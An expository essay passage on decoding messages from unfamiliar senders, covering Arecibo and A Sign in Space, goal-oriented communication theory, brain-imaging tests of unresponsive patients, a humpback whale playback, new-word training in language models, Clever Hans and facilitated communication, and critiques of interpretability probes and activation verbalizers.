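The estimated complexity of the Arecibo message dropped at the correct width. In a test on six other images, the correct width ranked first for four and in the top three for all six. In a larger test on 102 images, mostly photographs of objects, the correct layout had the lowest estimated complexity about 80% of the time. Zenil and colleagues then built a classifier that identified the correct layouts almost perfectly, but they tested it on the same images they had used to build it and warned that it would not generalize to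 others.

The method's resistance to noise depends heavily on how the test was set up. With the original 1,679 bits, the signal disappeared once more than about 1.5% of them were wrong. When the researchers enlarged every pixel into a 6 × 6 square, the method tolerated errors in about 30% of the bits. But the enlarged picture repeats each row six times, which makes its width much easier to find. A receiver also can't enlarge a stream of bits this way without first choosing a width.

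Zenil and colleagues call the method universal because their proofs don't depend on which code, programming language or probabilities someone starts with. The proofs apply in the limit of very long messages and unlimited computing. Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. That hardly matters for an endless message, but it could easily outweigh the difference in program length between two layouts of a 1,679-bit message. The method also assumes that the message is compressible and that the sender isn't trying to deceive. Both assumptions are reasonable for a helpful sender, but the first excludes efficient codes that look like noise.

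The companion paper, *Non-Random Data Encodes Its Geometric and Topological Dimensions* (Zenil, Abrahão and Ozelim, 2024), goes further and suggests that a signal with low randomness is more likely to encode a message. One of its own tests gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers took 402 characters from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and 402 characters picked at random, converted both to bits using a standard computer code for text, and flipped some of the bits. On their main measure, both became more random. The measure had evidently detected the regularities of the computer code, which were present in the random characters as well as in Darwin's sentences. A recording of the first pulsar, which carries no message, would also have low complexity if it were arranged in rows exactly one period long, because the pulses would line up in a column.

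In both papers, a message has "meaning" when it is in the layout its sender intended. In this sense the method recovers the meaning of the Arecibo message, but it would do so equally well if the human figure were an unrecognisable shape. It can find the shape of a picture, including the number of dimensions, but not what the picture refers to. In Science News' *Here’s how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*, Douglas Vakoch, who heads an organisation that studies interstellar messages, suggested that a reader who can find the layout without the prime numbers can then use the primes as an independent check on the result.

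### A Sign in Space

In May 2023, the artist Daniela de Paulis and a small team gave the public a message to decode. A European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted it, and three observatories picked it up and released the recordings. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), a community of 5,000 volunteers took ten days to extract the message from the radio data. It was an image of white dots on a black background, which they called the "starmap".

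The volunteers tried many ways of reading the dots, including as braille and Morse code, and some saw a mouse or an elephant in them. Nicioli reports in *Alien-like signal from 2023 has been decoded* (2024) that the designers would not even tell them when they were wrong, since real aliens couldn't either.

Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, suspected that the starmap came from a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. He and his daughter Keli worked on it for nearly a year. Their solution, which they submitted in June 2024 and which de Paulis quotes in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*, divides the grid into blocks of 2 × 2 cells. If a block contains exactly one white dot, the dot moves a quarter turn anticlockwise. All other blocks stay the same. Chaffin took the restriction to single dots from the header, a set of instructions at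 the start of the message. After 6,625 steps, the 625 dots briefly form diagrams of five amino acids, then scatter again. Clusters of one, six, seven and eight dots represent atoms of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen.

The solution would have been convincing even without the designers' confirmation. Even if the Chaffins had tried a thousand rules and examined every step up to the 6,625th, they would have seen fewer than seven million images, and five correctly drawn molecules would be extremely unlikely to appear among so few by chance. Anyone who runs the same rule on the starmap will also get the same picture.

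Nothing comparable limits what the amino acids might mean. The film shows the molecules breaking up and spreading through space if it starts with them, or scattered matter coming together to form life if it starts with the starmap. Ken Chaffin liked the idea that it represented life spreading between worlds, while Keli thought it might only mean "Hello!" The volunteers had not agreed on an answer by October 2024. De Paulis told Green Bank Observatory, in *A Sign in Space*, that she wanted to encourage multiple interpretations, so a real message might be less open to interpretation. A sender with something definite to say could add more pictures to narrow the possible meanings.

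### Mathematics as common ground

Lincos and the Arecibo message both begin with numbers because their designers expected any reader to know them. In 1985, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky supported this expectation with an experiment in which he and Daniel Bobrow had run thousands of very simple computing machines. Most stopped immediately or got stuck in loops, and the few that did anything more interesting were, in effect, counting. Minsky concluded that any mind that explores simple processes will discover arithmetic early, because so few ideas are both that simple and that useful.

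This argument shows that arithmetic is easy to find, but not that every intelligent species will look for it. The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Michael Frank and colleagues (2008) found that Pirahã speakers could match a row of objects they could see but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there were. Exact counting therefore seems to be partly a cultural invention. However, it is hard to see how anyone could build a radio telescope without measuring things, so whoever receives a radio message probably uses exact numbers.

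A reader who knows arithmetic may still not recognise it in a row of pulses. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part II* (2026) connects Freudenthal's starting point to his mentor, the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought that we get the idea of number from noticing one moment give way to the next. A series of pulses imitates this experience. The evidence for Brouwer's influence is indirect, since Freudenthal's book never mentions him. But the pulses convey a number only to a reader who hears three pulses as three separate events and counts them, rather than hearing a single rhythm.

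Brouwer's work also shows that mathematicians can share arithmetic and disagree about logic. He rejected the rule that every statement is either true or false, which most mathematicians accept, so "or" and "not" mean something slightly different in his mathematics. His mathematics and the standard kind agree about any particular sum, because anyone can calculate whether it is correct. A lesson that teaches "or" using only sums therefore can't show the reader which meaning the sender intends. This would not matter in the early lessons, but it could once the message made claims about infinitely many numbers.

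Researchers have tested whether people can decode such messages without help. In *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009), Busch wrote a 75,000-bit message and Reddick deciphered it accurately without knowing the code. In *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, Heller (2017) gave the public a mock alien message and asked six questions that only someone who had decoded it could answer. These tests can expose a badly designed message, since one that people can't decode will probably defeat other readers too. However, every participant had learned mathematics from other humans, so the tests can't show that mathematics is universal.

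## Building a shared code with a system that responds

Someone reading Lincos can't try out a sentence. If the sender could respond, a reader unsure whether the word RIK means "equals" or "is at least" could transmit "seven RIK four" and see what came back. Interaction lets a person test a guess directly by choosing what to send, even a message she expects to be wrong.

### Monolingual fieldwork

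Linguists work this way in *monolingual fieldwork*, where they learn a language from a speaker with whom they share no other. The American linguist Kenneth Pike demonstrated it in public for decades. He would meet a speaker of a language he didn't know, bringing objects such as leaves and sticks. He spoke only Mixtec, a language of Mexico, so that the speaker would not switch to English. He could usually work out some basic vocabulary and grammar in less than an hour.

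A session in an invented language might go like this:

| What the linguist does | How the speaker responds |
|---|---|
| Holds up a leaf | *tapo* |
| Holds up a stick | *suli* |
| Holds up two leaves | *tapo ren* |
| Drops a leaf | *tapo miku* |
| Holds up two sticks and says *suli ren* | Nods and repeats *suli ren* |
| Drops two sticks and says *suli miku ren* | Shakes her head and says *suli ren miku* |

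After the first line, *tapo* could mean "leaf", "green" or "your hand". The linguist can hold up a brown leaf to rule out "green" and put the leaf on the ground to rule out "hand". In the fifth line he runs a small held-out test by saying a phrase he has never heard, and the speaker accepts it. In the last line he gets the order wrong and she corrects him, so he learns that the number comes before the verb. A recording of ordinary conversation might run for weeks before anyone dropped two sticks, and it would not mark any sentence as incorrect.

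None of this solves Quine's problem, since his imaginary linguist could ask questions too. *Tapo* might still mean "undetached leaf part". But fieldwork quickly removes the ordinary doubts that matter for holding a conversation.

This works partly because the speaker and the linguist have so much in common. The speaker can see the leaf, understands that the linguist wants a word for it, and is willing to correct him. Even so, gestures can mislead, since a nod can mean "no" in Bulgaria. A polite speaker may also accept a clumsy sentence, so the linguist can occasionally offer one that is almost certainly wrong to see whether the speaker corrects it.

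### Goals and sensing

A mathematical theory describes what is possible without these advantages. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) imagined an extraterrestrial, Alice, who contacts a human, Bob. They saw that requiring Bob to translate Alice correctly would be unreasonable because, as with *ka* and *mo*, he might swap "left" and "right" throughout without either of them noticing. They instead asked what Bob wants from the conversation and whether he can get it.

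*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extended this idea to almost any purpose. Its model has a user who wants something, a server that may be able to help, and an environment that both can affect. For example, the user might be a laptop and the server a printer that accepts files only in an unknown format.

A *goal* consists of a description of how the environment can behave and a rule for deciding whether the outcome is a success. In the printer example, the rule might be that the printed page matches the document. This rule concerns the page rather than the messages, so it stays the same whatever format the printer uses.

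*Sensing* is the user's ability to check progress towards the goal. It is a yes-or-no test that the user can calculate from what it observes, and it needs two properties:

- It is *safe* if it eventually gives a "no" whenever the user is failing.
- It is *viable* if it keeps giving a "yes" when the user has a suitable protocol.

A camera pointed at the printer's output tray could provide both safety and viability. A light that comes on whenever the printer receives data would be viable but not safe, because it would also come on when the printer was producing gibberish. A test that always returned "no" would be safe but useless.

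Goldreich and colleagues call a server *helpful* if there is some user that could achieve the goal with it. They proved that, with good enough sensing, a single strategy works with every helpful server:

1. List all possible protocols, starting with those that have the shortest descriptions.
2. Use the first one until sensing gives a "no".
3. Move on to the next one and repeat.

If the printer is helpful, a protocol on the list will work. Safe sensing makes the user abandon the protocols that fail, and viable sensing makes it keep the one that works, so the user doesn't need to know in advance what kind of printer it has.

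Juba and Sudan first proved a result of this kind for a user who wants the answer to a difficult calculation. Suppose Bob wants the factors of 8,051 and Alice knows them, but she writes numbers in a way he has never seen. He can try one reading of her answer after another, multiplying the numbers each one gives him, until he gets 83 and 97, whose product is 8,051. He uses a program for each reading, and some of these programs would never finish, so he runs each for a limited time and returns to it later with more.

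They showed that a sufficiently powerful and helpful Alice lets Bob solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Bob checks her answers with an *interactive proof*, a series of partly random questions that are very likely to expose a false claim. For problems outside this class, he has no reliable check, and whatever method he uses, some Alice who could help somebody else will lead him to a wrong answer.

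### The cost of trying every protocol

The universal strategy is extremely slow. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible descriptions 20 binary digits long, and nearly as many shorter ones. A user who tries them in order of length may therefore need between one and two million trials to find a 20-bit protocol. At one trial per second, the shorter descriptions alone would take 12 days. For a 40-bit protocol, they would take about 35,000 years. Forty bits is only enough to store five letters in a standard text file.

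In general, no strategy can do much better. Goldreich and colleagues proved this by considering servers that respond only to messages that begin with a secret password. Such a server is helpful, because someone who knew the password could use it, but everyone else gets only silence and learns from a wrong guess only that it was wrong. In the simplest version of the argument, for any given user, there is at least one 20-bit password that takes an average of 262,144 or more failed rounds to find.

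Sudan's lecture slides *Universal Semantic Communication* (2009) list this slowness among the main criticisms of the work. Goldreich and colleagues regarded the strategy as proof that the problem can be solved, but did not recommend using it in practice. They suggested that a user should try the most likely protocols first. A laptop would then lose no time if its first guess at the printer's format was right, and could still try the rest of the list if it was wrong.

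They also conjectured that for some natural kinds of server the length of the search would grow only with the logarithm of a protocol's position in the list. If every failed trial gave a hint that ruled out half of the remaining protocols, the user could find one protocol among a million in about 20 trials. The speaker who corrected *suli miku ren* gave the linguist this sort of hint by telling him what was wrong with his sentence, whereas the password server would have treated every wrong sentence alike.

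### Communication without sensing

Without sensing, a user has no reason to keep the right protocol or abandon a wrong one. Goldreich and colleagues proved that a universal strategy needs sensing when the user performs the task only once. The user must eventually stop, and if it stops only after succeeding, whichever helpful server it has, its decision to stop is already a safe test of success.

The result is weaker for an endless series of tasks, because the user never has to declare success. If every printer in a building happened to accept the same format, a laptop that always used it would succeed without checking anything. But the laptop has no way to detect whether they all accept it.

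A test that is reliable for every helpful server must also cope with arbitrary behaviour. This is because a server still counts as helpful if it helps only users whose messages begin with a long string of zeros and behaves arbitrarily towards all others. Goldreich and colleagues used this argument to prove that, under certain conditions, strong sensing must be safe with all servers, including ones that help nobody.

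A user can succeed without understanding the server. Juba and Sudan explicitly declined to conclude that the user had learned the server's language. Asked whether the user learns the language, Sudan answered "Formally No!" but "Functionally Yes!", since the user solves problems that it could not have solved alone. The user is like a tourist who can reliably get coffee by saying a memorised phrase.

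The guarantee also requires that past mistakes never make the server permanently unhelpful. A user who can reset the server can recover quickly, because a reset erases the effects of a failed attempt, but an exhausted patient or a whale that has swum away can't be reset.

### Imagery protocols for unresponsive patients

Some patients with brain injuries are awake at times but show no outward sign of awareness, a condition traditionally called a vegetative state. They may understand everything a doctor says. In that case, the doctor and patient already share a language, and the patient lacks only a way to reply.

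In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman in this condition, using the same type of scanner later used on the dead salmon. They asked her to imagine playing tennis in some periods and walking through the rooms of her house in others. Imagining tennis increased activity in an area that helps plan movement, and imagining the house increased it in areas used for navigation. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns.

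Owen and colleagues pointed out that the activity continued for a full 30 seconds, until they told her to rest, whereas a word normally produces only a brief response. They were answering the objection that the word "tennis" might have triggered the activity automatically, without her deciding to do anything.

Martin Monti and colleagues turned the two kinds of imagery into a code in 2010. They tested 54 patients and found five who could change their brain activity on request. They asked one of these patients simple questions, such as whether his father's name was Alexander, and told him to imagine tennis for one answer and a place he knew for the other. They read the correct answer from his scans for five of six questions, and on the sixth there was too little activity to read. Five random guesses would all be correct one time in 32.

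This method also deals better with the objection about automatic responses. A question about a father's name doesn't mention tennis, so a patient has to understand the question, know the answer and choose the matching image. Questions with known answers also serve as sensing, because researchers can use them to check whether the code is working before they ask something they can't verify, such as whether the patient is in pain.

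Scanners are expensive and hard to use with very ill patients, so researchers have also developed bedside tests with *electroencephalography* (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In 2011, Damian Cruse and colleagues asked 16 patients in a vegetative state to imagine squeezing their right hand or moving their toes. For three patients, a classifier could identify from the EEG which movement they had been asked to imagine.

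Andrew Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2013 and disputed this result. The trials had come in blocks of the same task, and the original analysis had not fully allowed for similarities between neighbouring trials. If a patient became drowsy or an electrode slipped, all the trials in one block might look alike for reasons unrelated to imagery. A classifier could then learn to recognise the block instead of the task. When Goldfine's team corrected for this and for multiple comparisons, the evidence that the patients had followed the commands was no longer significant. Cruse and colleagues defended their findings.

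The largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), combined scanning and EEG results from six centres in several countries. Of 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) responded on at least one test. Slightly more than half of these already showed some other sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes.

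Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside. Only 43 (38%) passed a brain test, so a negative result is weak evidence that a patient is unaware. The tasks require patients to concentrate for several minutes, which may be much harder than moving a finger once. Even healthy volunteers sometimes failed, with pass rates between 70% and 100% in the small groups the centres had tested.

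False positives are harder to measure, because nobody can ask an unresponsive patient whether a positive result was correct. The centres used automated analysis and corrected for multiple comparisons, and the staff who removed faulty stretches of EEG did not know how patients had done at the bedside. But a patient counted as responsive after passing either test, and for each test the researchers used the best result from the first day. If each test had a 5% false-positive rate, a patient who took both would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one false positive. False positives could account for some of the 60 positive results, but not most.

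The two methods agreed barely more often than chance would predict, scoring 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This could mean that each test misses many aware patients on different days, or that some of the positive results are false. The share of patients who passed also ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, perhaps because the centres recruited different patients and used different tasks. The 25% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for all unresponsive patients. It is also the share who could follow commands, and answering questions requires a further step.

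### A playback exchange with a humpback whale

Unlike the doctors, researchers who work with whales cannot explain the task in words. One option is to teach the animals a human-made code. *Bidirectional Interactions With Humpback Whale Singer Using Concrete Sound Elements* mentions earlier experiments in which dolphins learned more than 30 words and could organise them into sentences. More recent work tends to use the animals' own sounds.

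*Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence* (McCowan, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange with a humpback whale in Alaska. On 18 August 2021, the researchers recorded a "whup", which is probably a contact call, from a group of nine whales. The next day they played it through an underwater speaker. Twain, a female from the same group, stayed within 100 metres of the boat and called back. In 20 minutes the researchers played the recording 38 times and recorded 36 calls from her.

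In an ordinary playback experiment, the researchers choose the timing beforehand. Here, McCowan and colleagues played the first three calls at random intervals, then adjusted the timing to Twain's calls once she had answered. Observers on the upper deck, who did not know when the recording was playing, noted her breathing and movements. The researchers used these notes to divide the encounter into engagement, agitation (when she made wheezy or forceful blows) and disengagement (when she moved away).

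McCowan and colleagues then compared the delay between each playback and Twain's next call with the delay between her previous call and that playback. They counted two delays as a match if the shorter one was at least 41% of their total, as with 8.2 and 11.8 seconds. They estimated that matches were 9.9 times as likely during engagement as during agitation. They concluded that Twain had been actively taking turns and had noticed the timing of the playback.

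The timing is weaker evidence than it may appear because the researchers were deliberately responding to Twain. If she called at a fairly steady pace and they copied it, many of the waits between calls would match even if she ignored the speaker. Researchers could test this by replaying the exact timing of an earlier exchange to another whale. A whale that was taking turns should match that recording less well than it would match a partner who responded to it. Twain was silent for the 20 minutes before the playback and the 20 minutes after it, so the recording probably prompted her to call. It is less certain that she adjusted her timing to it.

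The study was also limited to one whale, and the researchers decided how to analyse the exchange only afterwards. Their comparison data from the previous day were six calls, which may have come from several whales. Playing 15 older recordings on other days had produced no response. McCowan and colleagues suggest that Twain may have answered because the call came from a whale she knew, or even from herself, but one success among many attempts could also have been luck.

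The researchers also had only one call and could change only its timing, which they thought might have frustrated Twain or made her lose interest. She and the researchers had no task that they could succeed or fail at together, so her replies showed that the exchange was continuing but not whether the researchers had used the call correctly. McCowan and colleagues recommend altering the sound itself in response to the whale. If a particular change reliably made whales approach or produce a different call, researchers could test a guess against that response.

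### New words for a model's concepts

A language model is easier to work with than a whale because it already responds to English, and a researcher can restart it after a failed attempt and repeat the same exchange thousands of times. But it may make distinctions that have no convenient English name. Early in 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed giving such concepts new words that both people and models could use.

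In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. The researchers added a new token, which served as a new word, and trained only its embedding. For instance, they added "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, to hundreds of questions and paired each question with a one-sentence answer. Training adjusted the word's embedding to make such answers more likely.

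They did this for seven concepts and tested each word on 100 new questions. Each score in the table is the percentage of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples that the new word closed. Without the new word, Gemma averaged 42.9 sentences per answer, compared with 1.2 in the examples, so a score of 98% means an average of about two sentences.

| Concept | New word | Description based on the model's answers | Best one-word synonym |
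|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The last two columns come from asking the model what the word meant, although its training had included no definitions. For the word that produced wrong answers, the model described "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt" in one reply. Hewitt and colleagues tested such replies with *plug-in evaluation*, in which they put the description or synonym into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. This is a form of sensing because it lets the researchers reject a description that sounds right but doesn't produce the same behavior.

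The descriptions did well on this test, but they were partly the work of a second model. Gemma answered a 12-part questionnaire about each word, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model, turned the answers into an instruction. If a word makes Gemma write short answers, Gemma's questionnaire replies may also be short, and Gemini could notice this even if Gemma never mentioned it. Hewitt and colleagues suspected that something similar had happened with the frequent use of "like".

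Some of the synonyms also seem to come from how the training started. Each new embedding began as a copy of an ordinary word's embedding, "accurate" for the three concepts about length and "single" for the other four. The model gave "exact", "precise" and "accurate" as synonyms for the word for short answers, and "solitary", "lone" and "single" for the word that made it overuse "like". These synonyms fit the starting words well but don't describe what the new words did.

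Hewitt and colleagues use the term *machine-only synonyms* for synonyms that affect models in a way people would not expect. In an informal experiment with one-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the new word. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Asking Gemini-2.5-Flash for a "lack" answer reduced its median from 37 sentences to 4. Both models come from Google, so the effect may depend on something in their training that other companies' models don't share.

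People already have words for brevity and flattery, so a concept with no everyday name was a better test of the original proposal. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than a reference answer, along with words for short answers and answers with more numbers. The word for higher-probability answers produced them 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. For short answers, the examples worked better, succeeding 92% of the time compared with 74% for the word. A new word therefore seems most useful when neither a description nor a few examples can easily convey the concept.

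### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A new word of this kind lets people ask a model to use a concept, but they may still not understand the concept themselves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself rather than by studying human games.

The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from weaker alternatives. To select concepts worth teaching, they checked whether another version of the network could learn each one from examples and whether it was already common in human play. Instead of defining each concept, they represented it with *prototypes*, chess positions in which it mattered strongly, much as Pike used leaves and sticks in his demonstrations.

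Four leading grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better after studying the examples. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that human players lack, but that top players can learn some of it.

Because the test used new positions, the players could not have improved simply by memorising the answers. But they might have improved because they had warmed up or become used to AlphaZero's general style. With only four players, a set of positions that happened to be easier could also make a noticeable difference. Researchers could show a second group AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the concepts, then give both groups the same final test. If the group that studied the concept examples improved more, those examples would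 probably be responsible.

Chess also lets researchers check whether the moves AlphaZero teaches are good. If a grandmaster copies one of its moves, that shows only that they agree, but researchers can test the move by having other strong programs play on from the position.

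## When the reader supplies the meaning

A person can test a guess on a source that responds, but she may be unknowingly producing the responses herself. She may cue the source to give the answer she expects, or interpret its responses so loosely that she would find that answer in anything. An honest person can make either mistake and have trouble noticing it.

### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, spent several years teaching his horse, Hans. By 1904 Hans could apparently add fractions, tell the time and spell names by tapping a hoof. A commission of 13 people, including a zoo director, a vet and a circus manager, watched Hans that September and found no trick. Von Osten didn't charge for the shows, and Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away.

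The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested whether Hans could answer when nobody present knew the answer. In one experiment, published in 1907, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear without hearing the other's, and Hans had to tap out the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the trials knowing both numbers, he got 29 of 31.

Pfungst eventually noticed that people who had asked a question leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, which prompted Hans to start tapping. When he reached the number they expected, their heads rose slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst then took the horse's place. He asked 25 people to think of a number and tapped until he saw their heads move. All but two gave him the cue without realising it.

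So Hans was responding to a real signal, but all it told him was when to start and stop. The questioner did the arithmetic.

### Facilitated communication

In *facilitated communication*, a helper called a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who is typing. The method spread from Australia to the United States around 1990. People with severe autism who had never appeared able to read began producing fluent sentences. Some messages accused parents of sexual abuse, and authorities removed children from their homes.

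In 1993, Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested 12 people and nine facilitators at an autism programme in New York State. They showed each participant a picture of a familiar object and asked for its name. In some trials the facilitator saw no picture. In others the facilitator saw either the same picture or a different one, and neither person could see the other's. No participant typed the name of a picture that the facilitator had not seen. When the pictures differed, the typed answer was often the name of the facilitator's picture. In the same year, Michael Eberlin and colleagues tested 21 young people with autism and ten facilitators, and found no hidden literacy in any of the young people.

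Defenders of facilitated communication objected that tests are stressful and that some disabled people have trouble finding words. These problems might explain a blank page or a wrong word, but not why the wrong word matched a picture that only the facilitator could see. The facilitators were generally sincere and guided the person's hand without noticing, much as the people questioning the horse Clever Hans moved their heads.

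### The blind test

Pfungst and Wheeler used the same method, which was to give the source some information that the reader lacked and see whether it came through. The reader here can be a person or a machine. The table shows what to expect in three kinds of trial, assuming the source is willing and able to answer:

| Source sees | Reader sees | Answer if it comes from the source | Answer if it comes from the reader |
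|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | "Key" | "Key" |
| Key | Nothing | "Key" | A guess |
| Key | Cup | "Key" | "Cup" |

Everyday use of facilitated communication resembled the top row, where both explanations predict the same answer, so years of successful conversations added almost no evidence. But a few trials of the other kinds can be decisive. If an experimenter picks one of ten pictures at random each time, a reader with no information has a 1 in 100,000 chance of naming five in a row correctly.

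The trial with the cup is especially useful because it can show positively that the reader is the author. A wrong guess in the middle row might only mean that the source was tired or confused. For the same reason, failing a blind test doesn't show that a source has nothing to say. Many conscious patients, for example, have failed brain tests.

The tripod tablet from Pylos provided a test of Ventris's decipherment of Linear B, because he had worked out his sound values without using it. The test was similar to secretly giving the writer a number and checking whether the reader can recover it, which is impossible when the scribe is dead.

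### Decoders that can find anything

A reader can also supply the meaning through the decoding rules. Suppose someone lays 4,000 pebbles in a row on a beach and writes a codebook that pairs each pebble with a line of *Hamlet*. Anyone with the codebook can then read the whole play from the pebbles. A different codebook would turn the same pebbles into *Macbeth*, because all the words come from the codebook and the pebbles only mark the position of each line.

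The pebbles can still carry a message if somebody chooses among them. If a friend secretly picks one pebble and leaves it on the doorstep, the reader learns which of 4,000 lines she chose, which is about 12 bits of information. The reader would still recover those 12 bits in a blind test.

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Take a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock that nobody would call a computer. The rock's exact physical state is never the same twice, because its temperature and surroundings keep changing:

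| Moment | State of the rock | Label for the alternating machine | Label for a different machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₁ | A | A |
| 2 | r₂ | B | A |
| 3 | r₃ | A | B |
| 4 | r₄ | B | B |

If "A" means "r₁ or r₃" and "B" means "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through ABAB, as the machine does. With other labels, it goes through AABB. Putnam concluded that if implementing a computation only requires a labelling like this, every ordinary object implements every machine of this kind.

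Choosing the labels takes one binary choice per moment, so they contain exactly as much information as the sequence they produce. They also can't be used to predict the fifth moment. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a real implementation would have to behave correctly even if the situation had been different, and that its parts have to correspond to parts of the computation. A calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 3 would have shown 6 if someone had pressed 4 instead of 3, but nothing about the rock supports a claim like that.

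Researchers who study neural networks face a version of this problem. Many use a standard called *causal abstraction*, which says that a network implements an algorithm if some map links the network's internal states to the algorithm's steps, so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching step. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted map can link any network to any algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces a different internal state, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the state and then compute what the algorithm would do. In their experiments, such maps even linked algorithms for a task to language models with random settings that could not do the task.

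Most researchers avoid this by allowing only *linear* maps, which multiply each number in an activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. But that assumes networks store information linearly, which is part of what the researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow.

### Limits and controls

A decoder with many possible settings, like a cipher with many possible keys, needs much more data before its success counts as evidence. Suppose a decoder involves 1,000 binary choices, so it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. Some setting may then fit whatever list of 1,000 yes-or-no answers it is given, even one made by tossing a coin. But if the list is 10,000 coin tosses long, the chance that any setting fits all of it is at most 2⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰.

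It is difficult to count the effective choices in a trained probe, but researchers can measure how easily it learns nonsense. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed this in 2019. They gave every word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be 17 and "ran" always 4, and trained a probe to predict the labels from activations. They called this a *control task*. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They then defined

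selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe and a small neural network applied to ELMo, a 2018 language model, both identified parts of speech about 97% of the time. On the control task, where the labels were meaningless, the linear probe scored about 71% and the neural network about 93%. Because the neural network did nearly as well on meaningless labels, its success on parts of speech was much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

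Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, and researchers need an intervention to find out whether the network uses it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, take as their standard an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong that the model used the Texas feature to reach its answer, the answer could easily have stayed the same.

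Researchers who use interventions still need to limit the decoder. Causal abstraction includes interventions, and the proof by Sutter and colleagues still applies to it. The Dallas experiment is convincing partly because the researchers had a simple description of each feature before they saw how the answer changed.

### Activation verbalizers

An *activation verbalizer* is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. Unlike a probe's output, its descriptions can include things nobody asked about. It also has a lot of freedom in how it decodes the activations, because it has billions of parameters and a large store of facts of its own.

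*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier methods of putting activations into words. *Patchscopes* inserts an activation into a prompt for an ordinary model, while *LIT* trains a model to answer questions about activations. Both had done well on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues compared them with a model that answered from the original text without seeing any activations. With Llama 3, a model from Meta, the text alone and LIT both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With a model from Mistral, the text alone scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. LIT did better than the text alone on a few topics, such as which sport an athlete plays, but on average the activations added nothing to what the text supplied.

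This doesn't show where a verbalizer's answers come from, because both models know that Japan uses the yen. Li and colleagues therefore made up people and trained the model under study, the target, on their biographies. They asked about each person's country, favourite food and four other preferences. These are the results for LIT, across the six questions:

| What the target had learned | What the verbalizer had learned | Correct answers |
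|---|---|---|
| Made-up people with preferences that suit their names | Nothing about them | 1–72% |
| The same people with the preferences shuffled | Nothing about them | 0–8% |
| Made-up people with made-up preferences | Nothing about them | 0% |
| Nothing about them | Made-up people with made-up preferences | 12–45% |

The verbalizer's apparent success in the top row could come from guessing a person's country from the name. After shuffling, such guesses no longer worked, and the verbalizer got almost nothing right. In the last row, it gave correct answers that the target had never learned. It could apparently recognise the name from the activation and supply the rest itself, much as the facilitators typed the name of a picture that only they had seen. Each question in that test had at most ten possible answers, so the verbalizer probably got some right by luck, but it could only have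 learned the made-up options from its own training.

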